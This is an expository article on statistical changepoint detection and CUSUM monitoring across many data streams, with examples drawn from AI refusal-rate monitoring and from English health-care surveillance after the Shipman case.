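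F(s) = min over t of [F(t) + cost of the segment from t + 1 to s + penalty].

The analyst solves this for s = 1, 2, 3 and so on, which takes time proportional to n². Killick and colleagues' method, PELT (pruned exact linear time), speeds this up by discarding candidates for the last changepoint. If F(t) plus the cost of the segment from t + 1 to s is at least F(s), then for any later day, a last changepoint at s will be at least as good as one at t, so the algorithm can permanently drop t without affecting the result.

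The computing time is proportional to n only if changes keep occurring as the record grows. A stream with one change in three years allows little pruning, but a full search of 1,000 daily scores involves only about 500,000 segments, which a modern computer can handle easily.

Killick and colleagues compared PELT with binary segmentation on hourly wave heights in the North Atlantic from 2005 to 2012, looking for switches between calm and stormy periods. PELT found 17 changes, while binary segmentation found 6 and missed every transition between 2008 and 2012. In simulations with a small, fixed number of changes, the difference in accuracy was negligible. An exact method is guaranteed only to minimise the cost function. If the scores are noisy, the set of changes that minimises it can still have the wrong dates.

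### One date for many streams

For a single stream, the error in dating a shift of size d is typically on the order of 1/d² observations, however long the record. With a shift of 0.1 and one observation a day, this is 100 days, and the average error is about three times as large. A team with only one stream could therefore wait 605 days for the alarm and still not know in which year the change happened.

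If many streams change on the same day, combining their records dates the change far more accurately. Bai (2010), in *Common breaks in means and variances for panel data*, studied this for economic series, such as the growth rates of many countries after an oil price shock. For each candidate day, Bai's method computes the squared errors of each series around its own averages before and after that day, and adds them up across all series. The estimate is the day with the smallest total, which is also the day with the largest sum of squared C(b) values. Because the method adds squares, a rise in one series does not cancel a fall in another. This is useful if a new safety filter makes some customers' refusals rise and others' fall.

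Bai proved that the probability of choosing exactly the right day tends to 1 as the number of series grows, provided the squared shifts add up to a large enough total. This holds even with a single observation after the change. In a simulation with 10 observations per series and shifts drawn at random between −2 and 2, one series gave widely scattered dates, while 100 series together gave the right date every time.

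Bhattacharjee, Banerjee and Michailidis (2017), in *Common change point estimation in panel data*, showed that the error in the estimated date is of the order of 1 divided by the sum of the squared shifts. If all 1,000 streams of the running example shift by 0.1, the sum is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, and the error is of the order of 0.1 days. The error is small because combining the streams reduces the noise. For example, when all the streams shift equally, the analyst can average them. The average of 1,000 independent streams has a standard deviation of 0.032, so a shift of 0.1 is 3.16 standard deviations. A single day's average falls on the wrong side of the midpoint between the old and new means only 6% of the time. With a long record, Bai's limiting distribution implies that the estimated date is exactly right about 88% of the time and seldom more than a day out. Even a rollback after two days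 would usually be detectable.

Bai's sum of squares does slightly worse here than plain averaging because it must estimate two averages for every stream. By a rough calculation, it finds the exact day about 80% of the time with 500 days on each side of the change, and about half the time with 30 days after it. Averaging first is therefore better when there is good reason to expect every stream to move the same way. All these figures assume independent streams, and shared noise can make the estimated date much less accurate.

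Bai warns against dating each stream separately and averaging the dates. Streams that didn't change produce arbitrary dates, which may not centre on the true one. Even if all 1,000 streams had shifted by 0.1, the error in each date would have a standard deviation of about 510 days, so the average would have a standard error of about 16 days.

### When only a few streams change

If only a few streams change, the others add only noise to a sum or an average. Cho and Fryzlewicz (2016) introduced sparsified binary segmentation in *Multiple change-point detection for high-dimensional time series via Sparsified Binary Segmentation*. The method sums only the CUSUM statistics that pass a threshold. Their examples concern changes in a series' variability and its correlation over time, rather than in its average. When one series in 100 changed, the average of the CUSUM statistics peaked far from the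 true date, while the maximum and the thresholded sum both found it. When 50 series changed, their strong correlation over time produced spuriously large values, and the maximum failed while the average and the thresholded sum succeeded.

The thresholded sum did well in both cases, but the changes were large enough to push C(b) past the threshold in individual series. A shift of 0.1 halfway through 1,000 days gives an average C(b) of 1.6. With a threshold of 3.72, fewer than 2 in 100 of the affected streams would pass at the true date, so the method would discard nearly all the evidence.

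Wang and Samworth (2016), in *High-dimensional changepoint estimation via sparse projection*, combine the streams into one weighted sum instead of using a cut-off, and estimate when the change happened from that sum. The ideal weights are proportional to the shifts, which are unknown. To estimate the weights, Wang and Samworth arrange the CUSUM statistics, with their signs, in a table with a row for each stream and a column for each split. Without noise, every row would have the same shape, scaled by that stream's shift. Their algorithm finds the weights that best fit this pattern. It also pushes small entries towards zero, because it assumes that most streams haven't changed.

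In their illustration, with 1,000 streams and three changes that each affect 40 of them, the method placed all three close to their true positions, including the smallest, which averaged about 0.1 per affected stream. But the weights are hard to estimate when shifts are that small. In another of their simulations, 30 of 1,000 streams shifted by about 0.09 in a record of 500 observations, and the estimated weights were on average 75 degrees away from the ideal direction. At that angle, the weighted sum keeps only about a quarter of the shift that ideal weights would give. When the shift was ten times as large, the angle fell to about 8 degrees and the weighted sum kept almost all of it.

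### When the streams change on different dates

This precision depends on the streams sharing one changepoint. Suppose the provider introduces the new filter gradually, to ten customers a day over 100 days. The average over all 1,000 streams then rises by 0.001 a day instead of jumping by 0.1. A method that looks for a single jump will place it near day 50 of the rollout, which is 25 days off for the typical customer and 50 days off for the first and last. The error formula would still give a margin of about a day, and adding more streams would only locate the middle of the rollout more precisely.

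Bai notes that the estimate can still be useful as the average of the separate dates. In the early 1990s Joseph and Wolfson had proposed a model in which each series has its own date and the analyst estimates the distribution of these dates. Their model requires all series to have the same distribution before the change and the same distribution after it, so data from customers with different baselines would first need careful standardisation. *A new test for common breaks* describes a way to check whether the dates coincide.

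Estimating a separate change date for each group doesn't help much at a shift of 0.1. For the ten customers who receive the filter on the same day, the squared shifts add up to 0.1 and the average error is about 30 days, which is larger than the error from assigning every customer the middle date of the rollout. The phishing campaign presents the same difficulty if its organiser starts using the 200 accounts at different times over several weeks, and the team has no rollout schedule from which to work out which accounts belong together.

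## 1974 onwards: when successive observations are correlated

Johnson and Bagshaw (1974), in *The Effect of Serial Correlation on the Performance of CUSUM Tests*, dropped the assumption that scores are independent from day to day. They studied a one-sided CUSUM under two simple models. In a first-order autoregression, each score's deviation from the baseline is a fixed fraction f of the previous deviation plus a fresh random shock, so the effect of a shock fades gradually. In a first-order moving average, each shock affects only two successive scores.

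Under both models, the running sum still behaves over long stretches like the continuous random path behind the earlier ARL formulas, but with a different variance. Chin and Apley (2008) recount in *Performance and Robustness of Control Charting Methods* that if the sum has no average slope, the ARL is roughly h²/v, where v is the variance the sum gains per observation. Under the autoregression, a coefficient of 0.3 cuts this ARL to 54% of its value for independent scores, and 0.5 cuts it to a third. The ARL falls much further when the sum has its usual downward slope before a change.

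### The long-run variance

Correlation leaves the spread of single scores unchanged and alters the spread of their sums. The sum of n independent scores with a standard deviation of 1 has a variance of n. If the scores are correlated, every pair also contributes its covariance twice. In a first-order autoregression, scores k days apart have a correlation of f^k, so for long sums the variance per day approaches

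1 + 2f + 2f² + 2f³ + … = (1 + f)/(1 − f).

This total is the long-run variance. For f = 0.3 it is 1 + 0.6 + 0.18 + 0.05 + …, or 1.86. High scores tend to come in runs, so the CUSUM climbs further by chance than it would with independent scores.

Byrd (1980), in *A Review of CUSUM Sequential Control Procedures*, gives the formula that Bagshaw and Johnson published in 1975 for a sum with an average slope of m per observation. The expected time to reach the threshold is

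T ≈ (h/m) × (e^−c − 1 + c)/c, with c = 2mh/v.

The slope m before the change gives the ARL, and the slope after it gives the delay. In the running example, each day adds 0.1x − 0.005 to the sum, so m is −0.005 before the change and +0.005 after it. With f = 0.3, v is 0.01 × 1.857, or 0.0186. The threshold of 4.0, which was set for independent scores, now gives c = −2.16 and a false alarm about every 2,000 days instead of every 10,000. The team has to raise the threshold to 6.4 to restore the intended rate. With that threshold, c is 3.45 after the change, and the delay is about 920 days instead of 605.

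The table repeats the calculation for other values of f.

| f | Long-run variance | ARL with the threshold for independent scores | Delay with the threshold reset for an ARL of 10,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.54 | 183,000 days | 388 days |
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 days | 605 days |
| 0.1 | 1.22 | 5,400 days | 695 days |
| 0.3 | 1.86 | 2,000 days | 920 days |
| 0.5 | 3 | 880 days | 1,250 days |
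| 0.7 | 5.67 | 360 days | 1,810 days |

Even a correlation of 0.1, which is hard to see in a plot, nearly doubles the number of false alarms. Negative correlation reduces it, and might arise if customers who send many requests one day have less left to do the next. A team that ignored a coefficient of −0.3 would have almost no false alarms, but it would wait about 690 days for a detection that could have come in 388 days.

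### Rescaling the threshold

The simplest remedy is to keep the chart and reset its threshold, as in the last column. According to Byrd, Bagshaw and Johnson found that the best value to subtract from each score is still the midpoint between the old and new averages, so nothing else has to change.

The hard part is estimating the long-run variance. Real scores often combine a persistent component with fresh noise each day, so putting the correlation between neighbouring days into the autoregression formula can give the wrong value. *EWMA and CUSUM Control Charts in the Presence of Correlation* (1997) studies a model of such scores and finds that the correlation can matter a great deal. Suppose half of a stream's variance comes from a component with f = 0.9 and half from independent noise. Neighbouring days then have a correlation of 0.45, for which the autoregression formula gives a long-run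 variance of 2.6. The correct value is 10, and a chart set for 2.6 would give a false alarm about every 900 days. *Monitoring autocorrelated processes using a distribution-free tabular CUSUM chart* (Lee, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2009) avoids this error by estimating the sum of the covariances at all lags from training data.

Even with the right model, estimating f accurately takes a long record. With 400 days without a change, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.05. A team that estimates 0.25 when the true value is 0.3 gets a false alarm every 7,400 days on average instead of every 10,000. Correlation also raises the standard error of a baseline averaged over 400 days from 0.05 to 0.068. A baseline that is 0.068 too low reduces the ARL to about 1,500 days, even with a correct threshold.

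### Charting forecast errors

Another common remedy is to forecast each score from earlier ones and run the CUSUM on the forecast errors, or residuals. If the forecasting model is exactly right, the residuals are independent and the ordinary threshold applies. For the autoregression, the residual is today's score minus f times yesterday's, both scores measured from the baseline.

A lasting shift shrinks in the residuals after the first day. On the first day of a shift of 0.1, the forecast relies on a score from before the change, so the residual contains the whole 0.1. From the second day on, the previous day's score includes the shift, which raises the forecast by 0.03 and leaves 0.07 in the residual. Larsen, Stockmarr and colleagues (2019) derive the general pattern in *Model Based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams*. For this model, the residual contains the full shift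 once and then a constant fraction 1 − f of it.

The residuals also vary slightly less than the scores, with a standard deviation of 0.954, so the lasting part of the shift is 0.073 standard deviations. An ordinary CUSUM takes about 920 days to detect a shift of that size, exactly as long as the rescaled chart, because forecasting removes the correlation but can't recover the information lost to it.

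Chin and Apley's simulations show how much correlation can delay detection. They tuned charts to give one false alarm every 500 observations and measured shifts in standard deviations of the random shocks. An exponentially weighted moving average of the residuals, which gives recent values the most weight, detected a shift of 1.5 in about 5 observations when f was 0 and in 130 when f was 0.9. Some charts are designed to detect a large first residual followed by smaller ones. At f = 0.9, one of these took 8 observations to detect a shift of 4, compared with 29 for the moving average. For a shift of 0.5 it was slightly slower, taking 376 observations compared with 354. The first residual helps only if it is large enough to stand out from the noise, which it isn't at a shift of 0.1.

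Larsen and colleagues apply the same idea to a moving window of residuals. In their simulations, the method detected changes about as fast as a well-tuned CUSUM on the residuals and more often identified the correct changepoint. All of these methods depend on the forecasting model, because the residuals are also correlated if the model is wrong. Chin and Apley count sensitivity to modelling errors among the most serious weaknesses of charts for correlated data.

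### Batches and resampled blocks

Averaging over longer periods weakens the correlation and doesn't require a detailed model. With f = 0.3, successive weekly averages have a correlation of only about 0.05. A team that treated them as independent would have a false alarm about every 7,600 days. This is much closer to the target of 10,000 days than the daily chart's 2,000.

The drawback of batching is that the chart can raise an alarm only once a week. That hardly matters for a shift that takes 920 days to detect, but a sudden large failure may go unreported for several days. *Influence of the Sampling Interval, Decision Limit and Autocorrelation* (Box and Luceno, 1998) also gives some evidence against batching as a general rule. It found that sampling more often and raising the threshold can considerably reduce false alarms without changing the rate of valid ones, even when the shorter interval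 introduces moderate correlation.

A team can also calibrate the threshold on its own past data. *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* proposes setting CUSUM limits with the bootstrap, which means drawing repeatedly at random from a stored record of unchanged scores. When the scores are correlated, the analyst draws blocks of consecutive days, because drawing single days would destroy the correlation. The analyst then joins the blocks into long artificial records and adjusts the threshold until these records give the intended ARL.

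Resampling in blocks preserves correlation only within each block. When f = 0.3, artificial records built from seven-day blocks have a long-run variance of 1.68 instead of 1.86. With 28-day blocks it is 1.81. But three years of data contain only 39 separate 28-day blocks, and resampling them cannot produce kinds of disturbance that did not occur in that period. An ARL of 10,000 days calibrated on 1,100 days of history is therefore partly an extrapolation.

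### Evidence that allows for the past

Another option is to build the dependence into each day's evidence. Suppose that, while nothing has changed, the factor that multiplies 1 + R each day in the Shiryaev–Roberts recursion averages at most 1 given everything observed so far. Then R grows by at most 1 a day on average, so its expected value at the alarm cannot exceed the expected time to the alarm. The guarantee that the ARL is at least the threshold for R therefore holds without independence. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2026) uses statistics with this property, called e-detectors, to monitor many dependent streams.

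The usual factor for a shift of 0.1, e^(0.1x − 0.005), fails the condition when scores are correlated. With f = 0.3, its average on the day after a score of 1 is about 1.03. A valid factor has to compare the likelihood of today's score, given past scores, with and without a change. For the autoregression, this is the likelihood ratio of the forecast residuals, so the team again needs a forecasting model. The team can choose a more cautious factor that remains valid under a range of models, but evidence then accumulates more slowly.

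### Cycles, sessions and retries

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that interactions with a deployed language model are dependent, because users adapt to earlier answers and tools create feedback loops. Xie suggests monitoring such data for a change in the distribution of a score given the past. The paper presents no usage data. The following examples use invented numbers, but they illustrate which kinds of dependence are likely to matter.

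The weekly cycle is the most visible pattern, but it is one of the least harmful when the chart is designed to detect small shifts. Suppose a stream's scores run 0.5 above average at weekends and 0.2 below it on weekdays. These differences cancel over a full week, so the cycle moves the small-shift CUSUM up and down by only 0.1, against a threshold of at least 4.0. The swing is ten times as large in a chart designed for a shift of one standard deviation. Longer seasons affect the small-shift chart more. If scores run 0.2 higher during a ten-week summer holiday, the sum rises by about 1.05 on average when it should be falling.

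For a predictable cycle, the analyst can keep a separate baseline for each weekday or each hour of the week. Jeske (2019), in *CUSUM Techniques for Timeslot Sequences With Applications to Network Surveillance*, developed CUSUM algorithms for computer networks that allow for such cycles in workload and traffic. A yearly cycle is harder to estimate, because a model released nine months ago has less than a year of data. Subtracting the score from seven days earlier also removes a weekly cycle, but a lasting shift then appears in only the first seven daily differences.

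Correlation between requests in the same session causes extra false alarms when the chart updates after every request. Suppose the customer's 400 daily requests come from 20 sessions of 20, and refusals within a session have a correlation of 0.2 because one user keeps asking about the same subject. The variance of the daily count is then 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 times what it would be for independent requests. A threshold set for independent requests gives a false alarm about every 450 days, and with a corrected threshold the secret filter adjustment takes about 1,600 days to detect. If sessions seldom run past midnight, the team can avoid the extra false alarms by charting daily counts and measuring the standard deviation from those counts rather than calculating it from the refusal rate, but detection still takes longer than it would with independent requests.

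Retries have a similar effect. If half of all refusals lead the user to try again and receive another refusal, refusals come in chains with an average length of two. The variance of the daily count is then three times what it would be if refusals were independent, the same increase as for f = 0.5 in the table. Counting only the first refusal in each chain removes this excess. Users may also learn to word their requests to get past the adjusted filter. The refusal rate then drifts back towards its old level, leaving the chart a smaller shift to detect.

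### Slow drift

The remedies for short-range correlation assume that scores vary around a fixed baseline, so the effect of a disturbance soon dies out. Changes in how people use the model move that baseline. When a customer's product gradually attracts different users, or programmers give the model longer tasks each month, the scores do not return to their old average.

Suppose a stream's average rises steadily by 0.1 standard deviations a year. Ignoring noise, the CUSUM stays at zero for the first half-year, until the average passes 0.05. The sum then grows with the square of the time since that point and reaches the threshold of 4.0 after about 720 days in total. With the threshold of 6.4, which was correct for f = 0.3, it takes about 870 days. Raising the threshold makes false alarms from short-range noise exponentially rarer, but the time the drift takes to push the sum from zero to the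 threshold grows only with the threshold's square root. Rescaling therefore cannot give such a stream an ARL of 10,000 days and keep the chart useful.

Comparing batches of different lengths helps to distinguish drift from short-range correlation. The analyst multiplies the variance of the batch averages by the batch length. With an autoregression of f = 0.3, this product levels off near 1.86 as the batches get longer. If the baseline also wanders with a standard deviation of 0.1 over a few years, the wandering adds about 0.28 for 28-day batches and 1.0 for 100-day batches, so the product keeps rising. A short record may end before the rise becomes visible.

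An alarm caused by drift reflects a real change in the stream's average, but not for the reason the team is looking for. The team can let the baseline follow recent scores, but a 90-day moving average would fully absorb a real shift of 0.1 within 90 days, long before a CUSUM on one stream could detect it.

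## 2003 to 2026: running a separate chart on every stream

The obvious way to monitor 1,000 streams is to run a CUSUM on each and investigate whenever one reaches its threshold. This method doesn't assume that the streams change together, and every alarm points to a particular stream. But each chart can give a false alarm, so running 1,000 of them makes false alarms more likely.

In the running example, one chart with a threshold of 4.0 gives a false alarm every 10,000 days on average. A thousand independent charts with that threshold give one about every ten days. To bring the whole set back to one false alarm every 10,000 days, each chart needs an ARL of about 10 million days, which requires a threshold of 10.8. At that threshold, a shift of 0.1 in a single stream takes about 1,960 days to detect instead of 605.

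Because the ARL grows exponentially with the threshold, monitoring ten times as many streams raises the threshold by only 2.3. For a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, that adds 460 days to the detection delay, and with a million accounts the delay reaches nine years. The added delay is much smaller for large shifts. For a shift of one standard deviation, going from one stream to 1,000 lengthens the delay from 15 days to 29.

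Separate charts also fail to combine evidence when many streams change at once. If all 1,000 streams shift by 0.1 on the same day, the first chart reaches 10.8 after roughly 530 days, but a chart of the streams' average would need only a few days.

### Family doctors after Shipman

English health care has provided the longest test of this approach on real data. Harold Shipman, a family doctor, killed more than 200 patients between 1975 and 1998, and was exposed by a badly forged will. Spiegelhalter and Best (2004), in *Shipman's statistical legacy*, report that a CUSUM could in theory have raised the alarm at the end of 1985, 13 years before his arrest. In practice, nobody had death rates for individual doctors.

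*Following Shipman* (Aylin, Best and colleagues, 2003), a pilot commissioned by the public inquiry into Harold Shipman's murders, charted yearly deaths among the patients of 1,009 family doctors from 1993 to 1999, with thresholds that allowed for the number of doctors. Charts designed to detect a rise of two standard deviations flagged 33 doctors, including Shipman. *An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates* (Billett, Kendall and Old, 2005) reports that a design for a rise of four standard deviations flagged Shipman and 11 others. At that rate, a system covering the roughly 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales would flag about 320.

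Billett and colleagues investigated the five of the 11 who worked in West Sussex. Their patients' death rates, adjusted for age and sex, were 45% to 139% above the county average, too far for chance to be a plausible explanation. Two experienced doctors read the notes of 153 patients who had died and found no evidence of poor practice. In 39 cases neither reviewer would have signed the death certificate from the file alone, but this seemed to reflect sparse records rather than suspicious deaths.

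The likely cause was nursing homes, which accounted for 37% of the deaths among these doctors' patients, compared with 22% in the county. The doctors with the most nursing-home deaths also had the highest death rates. Five doctors are very few for a correlation, but inquiries elsewhere reached the same conclusion. Billett and colleagues add that this explanation leaves questions open, because care in nursing homes can be poor and nobody knew what death rate to expect there.

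The charts had therefore worked correctly, statistically. These doctors' patients did die more often than average, and a longer record would only have made that clearer. A stricter threshold could not have isolated the murderer, Shipman, because he was not the most extreme outlier in the pilot.

### Allowing for differences between units

Death rates in the pilot varied more than thirtyfold between doctors, even after adjustment for age. Variation beyond what chance would produce in identical units is called overdispersion. If the analyst ignores it, a chart with enough data will flag almost any unit that differs from the average.

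*Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) generally recommends adding the variance between units to the variance from chance. Suppose a hospital expects 400 deaths and has 480. Chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 20, so the standardised score is 4. But if well-run hospitals differ by about 10% for reasons nobody has measured, that variation has its own standard deviation of 40 deaths. The combined standard deviation is √(20² + 40²), or 44.7, and the score falls to 1.8. For a small hospital with 30 deaths where 25 were expected, the score falls from 1.0 to 0.9. The adjustment matters most for large units, whose small differences would otherwise look highly significant.

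The analyst has to estimate the variance between hospitals from data that may include hospitals with poor care. Spiegelhalter and colleagues therefore adjust the extreme scores first, for example by replacing the highest and lowest tenth with the values at the cut-offs. This limits the effect of a few bad hospitals on the estimate, but if poor care is common, it becomes part of the normal variation and the charts won't flag it.

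With repeated scores, an analyst can also compare each unit with its own past. This avoids alarms about a doctor who has always had many nursing-home patients, but still detects a sudden rise in a doctor's score. It would have been a poor way to catch Shipman, because he had been killing patients for 18 years when the pilot's data began, and the murders would have been part of his baseline. Similarly, if someone opened an account for misuse, only a comparison with other accounts can reveal the misuse.

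### Two hundred thousand hospital charts

In 2007 the Healthcare Commission, then the regulator of English health care, began following up alerts about hospital deaths, and its successor, the Care Quality Commission, continued the work. The system covered about 1,200 patient groups in each of 160 hospital trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals. A separate CUSUM for every group in every trust would have meant scanning nearly 200,000 at once, but the regulator pooled some groups with few cases, so the actual number was smaller.

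The system produced about 30 alerts a quarter, and the regulator received others from a team at Imperial College London. Staff first checked whether a hospital's data recording or an unusual mix of patients could explain an alert. They raised 42 of the 85 alerts from the year to July 2008 with the hospital concerned.

One of the hospitals was Mid Staffordshire, which triggered alerts in both systems for various conditions from mid-2007. The trust repeatedly blamed errors in coding, the classification of patients' illnesses. An investigation that began in March 2008 instead found sustained excess mortality and many organisational failures. The charts alone could not distinguish this case from the one in West Sussex, where the innocent explanation was probably right.

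Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018), in *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, studied the Imperial College alerts, which came from charts for 122 diagnoses and procedures across about 150 trusts. Each chart had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in a year, which implies about 19 false alarms a year in total. The system produced about 90 alerts a year, so chance could account for roughly one in five.

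Of 154 alerts that the regulator pursued between 2011 and 2013, 69% led the hospital to find care it could improve. Coding alone explained another 14%, an unusual mix of patients explained 2%, and 11% required no improvement. In a quarter of the cases, the hospital thought failings might have affected patients' outcomes. These results look much better than those of the pilot with family doctors. But the study had no comparison group of hospitals without alerts, and a review of patients' notes may find something to improve in almost any hospital.

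The regulator's inspection programme did have such a comparison. It used combined standardised scores, rather than CUSUMs, to choose which trusts to inspect, and it also inspected a random sample of the others. Spiegelhalter and colleagues report that in 2006 inspectors overturned 26% of the high-risk trusts' claims to meet a standard, compared with 13% in the random sample. The scores clearly helped inspectors find claims to overturn, but looking only at the 26% would have exaggerated how much. An AI company could check its misuse alarms similarly by having reviewers examine some randomly chosen accounts without knowing which ones had raised an alarm.

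Following up the alerts took far longer than computing them. At Imperial College, the median time from a chart crossing its threshold to the letter informing the hospital was 15 weeks, and investigations that included a review of patients' notes took a median of one year. Repeated alerts for the same condition uncovered problems in care 52% of the time, compared with 75% for single alerts. This may be because the adjustment misses a lasting difference between patients, which keeps triggering the same chart.

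The approach is still spreading. NHS England's *Annex 4* describes the Maternity Outcomes Signal System, which uses a CUSUM-based chart to track stillbirths and newborn deaths among babies carried to term. After an alert, the unit must complete a safety check within eight working days, according to Clinical Services Journal's *NHS maternity signal system will spot and stop emerging safety concerns*. The charts cover whole hospital sites rather than individual staff, so an alert can lead to an urgent check without implying that any individual is at fault.

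### Limiting the share of false names

A regulator with 200,000 charts can accept some false alarms, provided most of the units it investigates have changed. The relevant measure is the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of flagged streams that have not changed. If no streams are flagged, that share counts as zero.

Benjamini and Hochberg published the standard way to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged streams that are false alarms, in 1995. The analyst computes a p-value for each of N streams and sorts them from smallest to largest. For a target rate q, the analyst finds the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most iq/N, and flags the i streams with the smallest p-values. With 1,000 streams and a target of 5%, a stream flagged alone needs a p-value of at most 0.00005, but if 20 streams are flagged together, 0.001 is enough. The threshold is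 looser for the larger group because one false alarm among 20 flagged streams is only 5% of the total.

Spiegelhalter and colleagues tried this on their charts, but the threshold moved with the data, which was hard to justify to a general audience. They found that keeping false positives below 10% of all crossings usually led to a threshold near p = 0.001, so they fixed it there. The fixed threshold only keeps false positives below 10% if at least about one chart in a hundred crosses it. If fewer charts do, a larger share of the crossings is due to chance.

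Gandy and Lau (2012), in *Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate*, adapted the procedure to streams that can change and recover. They let each chart continue after an alarm and treat the stream as changed for as long as its chart stays above the threshold. Restarting the chart at zero suits a factory, where the inspector stops and repairs the machine after an alarm, but a hospital keeps operating. They also cap the chart's value, because a very high CUSUM takes a long time to come down after the stream recovers.

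In their illustration, a stream is abnormal from observation 20 to 60. The capped chart signals from 33 to 66, while an uncapped chart keeps signalling until 86. If the chart instead restarts after each alarm, it signals at observations 33, 37, 49 and 56 and doesn't show when the abnormal period ends.

To flag streams on a given day, Gandy and Lau compute the probability that an unchanged chart would be at least as high as each observed chart. They use these probabilities as p-values in the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, and prove that this controls the FDR on any fixed day if the streams are independent and their normal behaviour is known. The proof holds whether a false discovery means flagging a stream that has been normal since monitoring began or one that has been normal since its chart was last at zero. It does not cover a stream that has recovered but whose chart has not yet returned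 to zero, so a hospital that has just solved its problem may stay flagged for a while.

### Why the first report can be entirely false

The guarantee holds for a day the team chooses in advance, such as the last day of each quarter. It no longer applies if the team waits for the first day on which the method flags anything, because that day depends on the data.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove that no method with a finite ARL can avoid this problem. If no stream ever changes, a finite ARL still guarantees an eventual alarm. If the team stops and reports when the alarm comes, it names at least one stream, and every stream it names is unchanged. This happens in every run, so the FDR is exactly one. Raising the threshold delays the report but leaves the FDR at one.

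This is a worst case over all situations and all rules for when to report. It doesn't mean that every list will be wrong in practice, since real changes do occur. But if an alarm will sooner or later sound by chance, a team cannot guarantee a 5% FDR at whatever time it chooses to report.

Their compromise lets the permitted error grow with the length of monitoring. *Error over patience* is the FDR at the time of the report divided by the expected time until the report, in the worst case. If this ratio is at most α, a team that expects to report within B days has an FDR of at most αB. To keep the FDR at or below 5% over 400 days, the team would set α to 0.05/400, or 0.000125. The same bound implies an ARL of at least 1/α, which is 8,000 days in this example.

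For the running example's ARL of 10,000 days, α is 0.0001. The FDR is then at most 5% for a report within 500 days and at most 10% within 1,000. After 10,000 days the bound reaches 100% and no longer limits the FDR.

### E-detectors and the e-d-BH rule

To meet such a bound, Dandapanthula and Ramdas give each stream an e-detector, the kind of statistic that also works for correlated scores. It starts at zero and never becomes negative. If the stream is unchanged, the statistic's expected value when the team stops is at most the expected time until they stop. With many streams, this must hold for every stopping rule with a finite expected stopping time, including rules that use data from other streams. The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic and a form of CUSUM qualify if their daily evidence factors take the past of all streams into account.

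Their rule for deciding which streams have changed, e-d-BH, applies the Benjamini–Hochberg idea to these values. With K streams, the analyst sorts the e-detectors from largest to smallest, finds the largest r for which the r-th value is at least K/(αr), and declares that the streams with the r largest values have changed. The table uses invented values for five streams, with α = 0.01, so K/(αr) is 500/r.

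| Rank r | r-th largest value | Value needed, 500/r | High enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 410 | 500 | No |
| 2 | 300 | 250 | Yes |
| 3 | 190 | 167 | Yes |
| 4 | 40 | 125 | No |
| 5 | 2 | 100 | No |

The largest rank that qualifies is 3, so the rule flags three streams. It includes the first stream even though that row fails, because 410 is well above 167, the threshold for flagging three streams. A fixed threshold of 500 for every stream would have flagged none of them.

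To prove this, suppose the rule names n streams. Each of them has a value M of at least K/(αn), so 1/n is at most αM/K. Each unchanged stream it names adds 1/n to the share of false names, so this share is at most α/K times the sum of the values of all unchanged streams. On average, each of those values is at most the expected time until the report. There are at most K of them, so the FDR is at most α times that expected time. The streams need not be independent, but the evidence factors must remain valid when the team can see all of them.

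### An experiment with 100 streams

Dandapanthula and Ramdas compared the methods on 100 simulated streams, 10 of which shifted by half a standard deviation at time 101. They ran each method until it flagged a stream or reached 400 observations, and repeated this 3,000 times. The error target was 5%.

| Method | FDR of the first report | Runs with a report before the change | Average delay if there was no earlier report |
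|---|---|---|---|
| Gandy–Lau, 5% at each time | 0.645 | 61% | 19 |
| Gandy–Lau, 5%/400 at each time | 0.003 | 0.3% | 51 |
| e-d-BH | 0.005 | 0.2% | 41 |

The unadjusted Gandy–Lau rule had an average delay of 19 observations, about half that of e-d-BH, but this average covers only the 39% of runs in which the rule had not flagged a stream before anything changed. In a separate simulation without any changes, its FDR was about 5% at each of three fixed times, as expected from the theory. However, it made at least one false report in 91% of those runs, because the small daily risk of a false report adds up over 400 days.

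Dividing the target by 400 fixes the Gandy–Lau rule but lengthens the delay. With e-d-BH, the delay falls from 51 to 41 and the error rate is similar. Both error rates are far below the permitted 5%, partly because the bound has to cover every stopping rule up to time 400. When the change came at time 251, the FDR of e-d-BH rose to 0.016 because there was more time for a false report before the change.

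The first report from e-d-BH is also incomplete, correctly naming an average of only 1.4 of the 10 changed streams. In a related experiment with the same shift, e-d-BH took 85 observations to have eight of the ten on its list at once, while a single fixed threshold for all streams took 104. With 50 changed streams, having 80% of them on the list at once took 77 observations with e-d-BH and 112 with the fixed threshold. e-d-BH was faster with more changed streams because a longer list lowers the value it requires of each stream.

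Much smaller shifts are still slow to detect. If 200 of the 1,000 streams in the running example shifted by 0.1, a rough calculation suggests that half of them would be on the e-d-BH list after about three years. With a fixed threshold, it would take about five and a half years to detect half of them.

### Evidence from the named stream

However many streams change, e-d-BH never flags a stream whose e-detector is below 1/α, the threshold when r equals K. In the running example this minimum is 10,000, which for the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic is about as strict as a chart on one stream with an ARL of 10,000 days. Even if all 1,000 streams shift together, a typical stream needs roughly 600 days to accumulate that much evidence.

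A more sophisticated rule could not do much better. Dandapanthula and Ramdas compare a case where a particular stream has changed along with several others to a case where only the others have changed. If the streams are independent, the data from the other streams look the same in both cases, so only the stream's own scores can distinguish them. A rule that seldom names the stream falsely in the second case must therefore wait for enough evidence from that stream in the first. As α becomes small, the shortest possible delay grows like ln(1/α) divided by d²/2, the same rate as for a single stream.

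A global alarm only has to detect that at least one stream has changed, so it can combine weak evidence from all of them. In a comparison with 50 streams, half of which shifted by 0.4, e-d-BH took 27 observations to raise its first alarm, while a rule that adds up all the CUSUMs took 8. The team therefore often knows that a group has changed long before it has enough evidence to say which members have.

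This matters most when a stream belongs to a person. An FDR of 5% describes a list on average and does not mean that each person on it is guilty with 95% probability. In the table of five streams, the third value of 190 was enough only because two other streams had higher values. If those two had been near zero, the third would have needed 500. This method is reasonable for deciding which files to read first, but a doctor or customer could fairly object to an accusation that depends on how suspicious other people look.

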